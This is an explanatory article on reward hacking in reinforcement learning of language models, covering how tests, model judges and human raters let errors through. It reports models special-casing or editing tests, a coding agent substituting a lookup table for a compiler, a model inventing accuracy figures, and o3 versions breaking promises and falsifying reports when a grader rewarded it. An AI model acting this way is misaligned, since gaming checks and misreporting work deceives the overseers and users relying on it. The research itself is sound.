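# How errors differ when reinforcement learning is graded by tests, by model judges and by people

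## Three ways to grade a model's work, and what it means for an error to look like success

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after first training a model to predict text in a very large body of writing. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of current models' ability in mathematics and programming, and it also shapes how they answer users.

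A program can compute the score, for instance by running the model's code on test inputs. Another language model can read the response and score it, or people can say which responses they prefer. All of these graders make mistakes, and because training strengthens whatever earns a high score, it strengthens bad work that was graded as good along with work that is good. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises in this way while its work gets no better or gets worse. The kinds of bad work that get rewarded depend on the grader, because a test run can immediately expose a flaw that a reader might miss, and vice versa.

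### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For any prompt, it could write many different responses, each with some probability, and training shifts those probabilities. The grader is whatever assigns a response its reward, the number that training is meant to increase.

In each round, the policy gets a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several responses, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The grader gives each response a reward, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the policy's weights to make responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a language model as the only source of reward and had a small model write eight responses to each of 32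 problems per step, for a total of 76,800 responses over 300 steps.

Many openly published reasoning models use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each response in a group of size G it computes an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all G rewards in the group.

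Suppose the policy writes eight responses and the grader accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the accepted responses is wrong, its advantage is still about 1.73, because the formula uses only the rewards. Training also makes a rejected response less likely even if it is right. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives".

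*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the group, however many of the responses are wrong. So the policy learns only from differences in the rewards its grader gives.

Practical implementations of the algorithm usually limit the size of each update, and many also penalize the policy for drifting far from the starting model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, note that some recent projects have dropped this penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. These measures limit how far and how fast the policy moves, but they do not check whether an accepted response deserved its reward.

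The success of training also depends on whether the model gives the desired behaviour enough probability at the start, according to Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The same is true of undesired behaviour, so Lyu and colleagues measure a loophole's "exposure", which is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the grader wrongly accepts it.

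### What each grader has to go on

Every reward stands in for something the designer wants but cannot measure directly, here called the intended quality. For a program, this might be giving the right result on every possible input. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all the usual graders as lossy compressions of the intended quality. What is lost depends on the information the grader has.

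A test-verified reward comes from a program. The program may run the policy's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones (unit tests), compare a final answer with an answer key, or check a formal proof line by line. Once somebody has written the checks, grading needs no human labour. But Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a test suite covers only a subset of what a specification demands, and unit tests don't check how the code arrives at its outputs. An answer checker can also be too literal. Gupta and Joshi mention that a checker that matches strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

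A model judge is a language model that designers have prompted or trained to score responses. It reads the question, the response, and often a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. With a rubric, the judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula combines the marks into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method as a way to extend training to open-ended tasks. A judge can assess an essay or an explanation, for which nobody could write a unit test. But unless its designers give it tools, it can't run code to check a response's claim that the code handles every case. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the model being trained learns to pass the rubric as that judge applies it, which can differ from meeting the objective the rubric's writers intended.

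Human raters read the same text, usually for a few minutes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program. They could run the programs, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Ten minutes per response is far too slow for a training run with tens of thousands of responses, and so human-judged reward normally reaches the policy through a reward model, a model that learns from a stock of human choices to predict which responses people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the recipe. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the rankings among it covered between four and nine responses per prompt. The reward model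 learned to assign each response a number r, such that the difference between two numbers gives the odds that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the two numbers are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% when they differ by 1 and about 88% when they differ by 2. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward model did all the scoring, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

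Two imperfect steps thus separate the policy from the intended quality: people's ratings approximate that quality, and the reward model approximates the ratings. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish three rewards: actual correctness, the judgments of hurried people, and the proxy used in training.

The first step is noisy. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported 72% agreement among people comparing summaries. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, they chose the same side 68.0% of the time, and only 58.6% where their first preference had been slight. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the disagreement between raters comes from individuals being inconsistent. In the second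 step, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose choices they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of new raters 69.6% of the time, which is not much below the rate at which raters agreed with one another.

A majority vote among raters can reduce this kind of noise. In the summary study, taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But a majority vote does not remove a bias that all the raters share. Wen and colleagues report that different people's ratings of programs correlated with each other at 0.63, but with actual correctness at only 0.49.

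Developers combine these graders. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, lists rule-based checkers for code and logic, model judges for science questions, a reward model for open-ended tasks, and a rubric judge for research reports.

### Errors that look like success

A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the probability of acceptance given a wrong response, and the false negative rate as the probability of rejection given a right one. They also note that what counts as an error depends on the designer's aim. If the aim is sound reasoning, a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, even though it matches the answer key.

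Some false positives are random grader errors. Those that follow a pattern matter most for training, because a policy can reproduce the pattern. A success-mimicking error is a wrong response with the features that the grader treats as signs of success. For a test suite, the feature is the expected output on the tested inputs. For a model judge it may be an orderly derivation, and for a human rater a confident tone. Such errors exist because every grader gives the same score to many different responses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score from a flawed grader. Training on those scores does not favor the proof, and if the policy produces the fabricated argument more often, that argument will receive more of the reinforcement.

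A policy's error profile is the kinds of error it still makes after training against a given grader, and how often it makes each. We would expect training to reduce the errors that the grader catches and to leave or increase those it misses. Two policies could therefore make the same number of errors but have quite different profiles. For example, one might fail on unusual inputs, while the other might write explanations that do not match the code.

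A model can exploit a grader's weakness without intending to, though "cheating" may sometimes be the right word. Wahi argues that, in general, the optimizer need not represent the weakness, since keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough to concentrate probability on outputs that exploit it. The simplest case involves no training. In best-of-n selection, a system draws n responses from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest score. If the scorer gives longer responses higher scores, the system returns long ones, even though the model has not changed and has no information about the scorer. A larger n makes it more likely that the pool includes a rare response that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

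Wahi also cites a production system whose job was to identify defects. A revised prompt raised the share of its rationales that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% after adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Wang and colleagues review some of the evidence that capable models sometimes reason about their evaluator and treat it as something to manipulate. Such reasoning presumably speeds up the search for loopholes. But training selects for errors that look like success with or without it, so such an error alone is poor evidence of what a model was trying to do.

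### One task, three wrong answers

The following case is an illustration, invented for the purpose. A user asks for a function that merges overlapping date ranges, and for an explanation of how it works. The user adds that the ranges come from a list of bookings in order of booking number, and so should need no sorting. (This is a mistake. The guest who books first may well arrive last.)

A correct function sorts the ranges by start date and then goes through them one by one. Where a range begins on or before the last day of the current merged range, the function extends the merged range to the later of the two end dates. Otherwise it starts a new one. The intended quality is that the function does this for every list and that the explanation is true of the code. The designer has written three tests, and the prompt shows them as examples:

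- 1–5 January and 3–8 January should give 1–8 January.
- 1–31 January and 5–10 January should give 1–31 January.
- 10–12 January, 1–3 January and 2–5 January, in that order, should give 1–5 January and 10–12 January.

One wrong answer contains no merging at all. It consists of three if-statements: when the input equals the first example, return the first expected output, and so on. Programmers call this special-casing. It passes every test, and since the tests never touch the explanation, any explanation will do. A rater who opened the code would see the trick in seconds, and a competent model judge should see it too. (The same tests could produce a false negative. A correct function that returned its dates in a different format from the expected one would fail all three.)

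A model judge grades another answer using a rubric that gives marks for sorting the ranges, handling an empty list, commenting the code and explaining the method. The response does all four, and its explanation correctly includes the step of taking the later end date. But one line of the code instead sets the end of the merged range to the end of whichever range came last. The judge finds every criterion in the text and awards full marks. On the second test the function returns 1–10 January and loses three weeks, so the tests catch the error that the explanation hid from the judge.

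In the answer that a human rater prefers, the model agrees with the user that the bookings are already in order, so it leaves out the sorting to keep the function short and fast. The rater has ten minutes, types in two overlapping ranges, naturally in date order, and gets the right result. The other response sorts the list and explains in a paragraph why the user was mistaken, which the rater finds less friendly. On the third test, the function that doesn't sort merges the early ranges into the first one on the list and returns only 10–12 January. The tests catch this error, and so should a judge with a line about sorting in its rubric.

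Catching either error depended on what the designer had thought to test. If the tests had not included the month-long range, the second answer would have passed them all.

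## How a grader's mistakes become a model's habits

Of the two kinds of grader error, random and patterned, the random kind is simpler, and it shows how much error training can survive.

### Random errors

Suppose a grader has a false positive rate of a and a false negative rate of b, whatever else a response contains. With rewards of 1 and 0, right responses earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which lowers both averages equally and leaves the gap between them as it was:

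$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that tosses a coin, since a and b are then both 0.5. If J is negative, the grader accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does during training. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. The grader then accepts a share q = (1 − b) − Jp of the responses, and the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). Because GRPO divides by σ, the average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of right response, one kind of wrong response and a step size η, p changes at the rate

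$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Apart from J, nothing on the right-hand side can change sign. If J is positive, wrong responses become rarer, and with unlimited training they disappear, however noisy the grader. At a J of zero the policy drifts without direction. If J is negative, wrong responses take over. So random errors with a positive J change the rate of learning but not its fate, hence the paper's title. (The formula also gives a rate of zero at p = 1. A policy that never answers a prompt correctly learns nothing from it, even with a perfect grader.)

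To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts at rates they chose. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt.

| False positive rate a | False negative rate b | J | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
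| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change follows the sign of J, as the theory predicts. In the two rows where J is 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation, σ, may explain part of this. A grader that rejects most right responses and accepts no wrong ones accepts very little, so σ is small and each acceptance counts for more. All the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean one.

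Some models can learn despite a surprising amount of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, for an average J of only 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Real training also has a limited budget, so a model that learns more slowly can end up permanently worse. Rad and colleagues calculate that when designers penalize drift from the starting model, training settles before the wrong responses have vanished, at a point that depends on J.

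Random grading errors, however, do not teach the policy any particular mistake. For a habit to form, the policy's errors would have to concentrate in fewer kinds. In the same model, when J is positive, the most common kinds of wrong response become less common relative to the rarer ones, and the remaining errors become more varied.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the prompt or on some property of the response, such as a keyword. A policy can exploit this kind of error, unlike a random one, by using the keyword more often. The false positive rate then rises during training even though the grader has not changed, and a J measured before training no longer describes how well the grader judges the policy's responses.

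A grader may have dozens of such weaknesses, and the policy will not find them all. The grader can reward a pattern only after the policy produces it, so Lyu and colleagues rank loopholes by exposure, which is the expected number of undeserved rewards for a pattern in each step of 256 responses.

If a policy shows a habit in 2% of its 256 responses per step, and the judge accepts that habit 61% of the time, the habit earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewards per step. Another habit that appears in only 0.5% of responses, but that the judge accepts 90% of the time, earns about 1.2. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second habit as the more serious flaw, but the first should take hold sooner because it earns reward more than twice as fast.

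Lyu and colleagues trained two policies that each produced two patterns of response. In one, the response claims that advanced analysis has shown the answer to be correct. In the other, it says that some theorem proves the answer and stops there. Both policies exploited the claim of advanced analysis first, after about 60 and 50 steps.

The main experiment used 14 patterns that contained no mathematics, ranging from a single bracket (some judges do accept near-empty answers) to fake system messages. The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and seven judges compared its answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. The model rarely produced the patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples,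 and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting models, so that a pattern common in one was rare in another. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern while the judge's tendency to accept it stayed fixed.

Before each run, the researchers measured how often the judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems and how often the starting model produced it in 4,000 responses. They then recorded which pattern had the highest exposure. During training, they counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test responses that showed it and passed despite being wrong had risen by five percentage points for two evaluations in a row.

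Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure, which is its false positive rate multiplied by its frequency in the policy's outputs. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 runs and was the most frequent in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure. The number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with twice the exposure was exploited in about half as many steps.

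The false positive rate is still a decent guide. Lyu and colleagues measured how well different scores separate exploited from unexploited patterns, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974 and the false positive rate alone scored 0.937. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, so if anything, higher accuracy went with more exploitation. One judge in the study was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one.

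All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, none of the 12 runs went wrong. The advantage formula suggests why. If a judge accepts one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each gets about 0.35. (These values are slightly lower than the formula given earlier would produce, because the researchers' software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation.) On a hard problem, a response that fools the judge is often the only one accepted, so it gets the larger advantage.

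For a pattern's average advantage to be positive, the judge must also accept it more often than the other responses in the group. In the first steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. A trick that works 61% of the time would therefore have a positive average advantage on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so another explanation is possible.

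Once the winning trick fills most groups, responses that use it are mostly compared with each other, and only a trick that the judge accepts even more often can still gain. In one of the two runs described above, the appeal to a theorem broke out 20 steps after the claim of advanced analysis and had replaced it by the end. In the other run, the appeal to a theorem had already dropped out of the policy's responses, so it could not spread. Exposure therefore predicts the first habit better than the last. Patching the first loophole may not help much. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the winning pattern in two of their runs, exploitation came only 10 and 20 steps later, with another pattern.

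It is uncertain how far this carries over to larger models, because the experiment used one small policy, 300 steps and a list of known patterns, and the planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. The prediction also held in all six further runs, which had two patterns in 3% to 3.8% of the data. In three control runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing. But ordinary training data can also introduce such patterns. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) in which six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six were hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

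### Delay, plateau or collapse

Once a policy has found a false positive, the damage can range from slight to total. Egashira and colleagues studied this using sums of three to six decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They deliberately added errors to the checker and measured how true accuracy changed. With an error-free checker, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 85.6%.

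Random errors did it little harm. It still reached 82.2% when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random. Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector stopped recognizing them as English. Both then learned arithmetic, somewhat late. To avoid a false negative, a model has to give right answers in another form, because wrong answers still get no reward.

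Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the checker accepted any answer within 10% of the true value, almost every response earned full reward by about step 50. That left no differences in reward to learn from, and the Qwen model plateaued at 69.2%.

Other runs rewarded any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of working that was mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Accuracy collapsed to 0.6% with "python", because rewarding that word also led the policy to write Python code, which it had no means of running, and make up the output.

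The theory of random errors cannot explain this collapse. Neither checker ever rejected a right answer, so b was 0 and J was 1 − a, which cannot be negative. Under that theory, training could at worst stall. But at the start of training, an honest attempt passed only about one time in five, while a response with the trigger passed every time. Training therefore favored the trigger and the bad arithmetic that came with it.

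To find out which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word trigger phrase. For each phrase they computed a conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect grader would give responses containing the phrase. It is positive if those responses tend to be right more often than the rest. Four of the phrases show how conditional advantage combines with frequency.

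| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward (maximum 1) | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase in its additions, which stay correct |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in otherwise sound working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt and give no answer |
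| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |

When a grader wrongly rewards a phrase that tends to appear in good work, training plateaus because the policy gets full reward before it has finished learning. If the phrase tends to appear in bad work, it leads to collapse when it is common at the start and dies out when it is rare. This agrees with the idea of exposure, as does a run in which an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training and did about as well as with a clean checker.

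The checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of how badly the policy will do. When the researchers halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted, by allowing errors on only one side of the true value, the checker made fewer mistakes but the policy did worse, probably because the reward now pushed it steadily to that side. How reliably a trigger earns reward also matters. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, there was a long delay instead of a collapse, and at 50% the policy no longer exploited it.

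Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with a trusted one at regular intervals. When they used the trusted checker in one step out of ten, training was delayed but no longer plateaued. To prevent a collapse, they needed it in every second step, which in practice might take nearly as many resources as using it throughout. In most cases the policy still kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so its rewards no longer favored any behavior over another, and the policy learned only from the trusted checker.

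Gupta and Joshi also conclude in their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger make training plateau or collapse, while random errors mostly delay it. They describe an intermediate class of errors that follow a pattern but give the policy nothing it can reproduce. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides an example with ordinary unit tests that let some wrong programs through. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the tests still distinguished correct programs from wrong ones on average, so J was positive. The share of false positives did not grow during training, which shows that a grader's errors do not always become more frequent as training goes on.

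The survey acknowledges that its evidence is lopsided. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Qwen models can behave oddly in this setting. In one case the survey describes, random rewards improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 percentage points on a benchmark, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero and should teach the model nothing. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems. Results from such a model may reflect what it already knew more than the grader's effect. Several independent experiments support the broad distinction between random and exploitable errors, but how much damage a given error does to other models is much less certain.

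### When the model reasons about its grader

All these habits can develop without the model intending them, but a capable model may also infer what the grader rewards and act on that.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of this on 21 July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. This differs from reward hacking, which is a way of getting reward. A model may hack out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering who is grading. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive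 Beliefs* (2026), the researchers stress that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other, although models with elaborate and general hacks are more likely to be reward-seekers.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what the designers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the two apart by changing what the model believes. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

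$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must be opposed, because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too and follow it for their sake. The documents described only what each party preferred, so they contained no model behaviour to imitate. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because models sometimes recognize such statements as a test.

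To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards pleasing the grader, perhaps because the starting model already did.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points of a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the grader gap grew from the early to the late versions, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between these other parties changed comparatively little, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

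Another test, of honesty, gave the model a programming task that required a tool it could get only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It did so 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the striking result is that it mostly kept its word once it believed the grader would reward honesty. A similar test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

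Reward hacking and reward-seeking may also strengthen each other. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The invented documents did not mention test files, so learning to edit them seems to have made the models more inclined to do whatever they thought a grader rewards.

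The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model would prove little. Fine-tuning on invented documents could also change a model in unintended ways, so differences between early and late versions fine-tuned on the same documents are better evidence than the size of any one gap.

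The model's written reasoning offers more direct evidence, though it is incomplete. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions reasoned explicitly about their grader in 30% to 32% of cases. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model discussed the conflict and answered 4. The two versions took actions aimed at the grader more often, in 39% to 42% of cases, so reading their reasoning would miss some of those actions.

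This second route makes errors harder to predict. Exposure depends on how often the policy has been producing a pattern, but a model that works out what its grader rewards could produce a pattern it has hardly ever used, without first being rewarded hundreds of times. If the designers replaced the grader, such a model might also change its errors as soon as it learned of the replacement, whereas a policy with a plain habit would keep its old errors until further training removed them.

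## What tests and answer checkers let through: solutions fitted to the checks

A test suite covers only part of a specification, so a program that returns the expected outputs for the tested inputs earns full reward, whatever it does with other inputs.

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 count only if they are also divisible by 400. The suite has three tests: 2023 should give False, 2024 True and 1900 False. Each of these functions passes all three (the percent sign gives the remainder of a division):

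```python
def leap_a(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0

def leap_b(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year > 1900

def leap_c(year):
    return year == 2024
```

`leap_a` contains an honest mistake. It leaves out the forgotten rule about 400, so it returns False for 2000. Whoever wrote `leap_b` knew only the rule about 4, saw the test for 1900 fail, and added a condition that made it pass. The resulting code is fitted to the visible tests and is wrong for 1896 and 2100. `leap_c` special-cases the tests and contains no rule about leap years.

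A test for 2000 would expose `leap_a` and `leap_c`, a test for 2028 would expose only `leap_c`, and a test for 2100 would expose only `leap_b`. A policy could also learn different things from being rewarded for each function. Forgetting the rule about 400 would not help on any other task. Patching code until the visible tests pass, or copying their expected outputs, can earn reward on almost any task that shows its tests.

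In the most extreme case, a model that can edit the test files changes the tests. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the chance to do this while solving arithmetic puzzles. Two learned to rig the tests or the puzzle through reinforcement learning alone. Of the six that first learned from partly rigged solutions, one ended up rigging 96% of its answers.

Real test suites can pass wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates on HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems, fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. They also cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair bugs in real software projects. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

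### What coding agents do with visible tests

One way to measure how far a program has been fitted to its tests is to run it on tests its author never saw. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run one suite, which tested each required feature separately. A hidden suite tested the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test might require all three in a single query. The specification called for such combinations and the reference solutions passed both suites, so a gap between a program's two pass rates shows how much the visible tests overstate its quality.

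All the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests.

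In the most extreme case, the agent was building a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up each program in the table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure favored whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it chose the table. As in best-of-n selection, choosing by score led to this failure without any training.

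Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece of code, and the pieces did not share the information they needed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count every such gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but part of it is probably lack of skill. Weaker models had larger gaps. Showing the agents tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler.

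Human supervision doesn't help much if the tests miss a whole category of behavior. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision. The compiler passed all of the established suite of more than 900 C programs used in its development. On SpecBench's tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible suite and 83.3% of the hidden one. It handled valid programs well, even those that combined many features. But it also accepted programs that C forbids, such as one that declares the same variable twice, because the development suite had no tests for rejecting invalid programs.

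A gap between scores on visible and hidden tests does not show whether the model noticed that it was departing from the specification. *ImpossibleBench* addresses this by making the tests contradict the specification. In one version, it changes a single expected output, for example from 2 to 3, so that a correct program fails. Models are told to put the specification first, so any program that passes has broken the instructions.

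OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that treated the altered test as a special case, while Anthropic's mostly edited the test.

The prompt's instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Under the same strict prompt, OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop, but the models could still write code that special-cased the tests.

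Impossible tests also occur by accident. If a test is wrong, a correct solution earns no reward, while one that special-cases the test earns full reward, so training on this kind of false negative would teach special-casing. This is a real risk when language models write the tests. In the SWE-bench audit, 61.9% of the tests that models had written to repair weak suites wrongly rejected the reference solution.

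Models can also take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks with weak checks. One task was to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. The visible checker only confirmed that the report contained numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, invented plausible numbers and saved an empty file. Its reasoning described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

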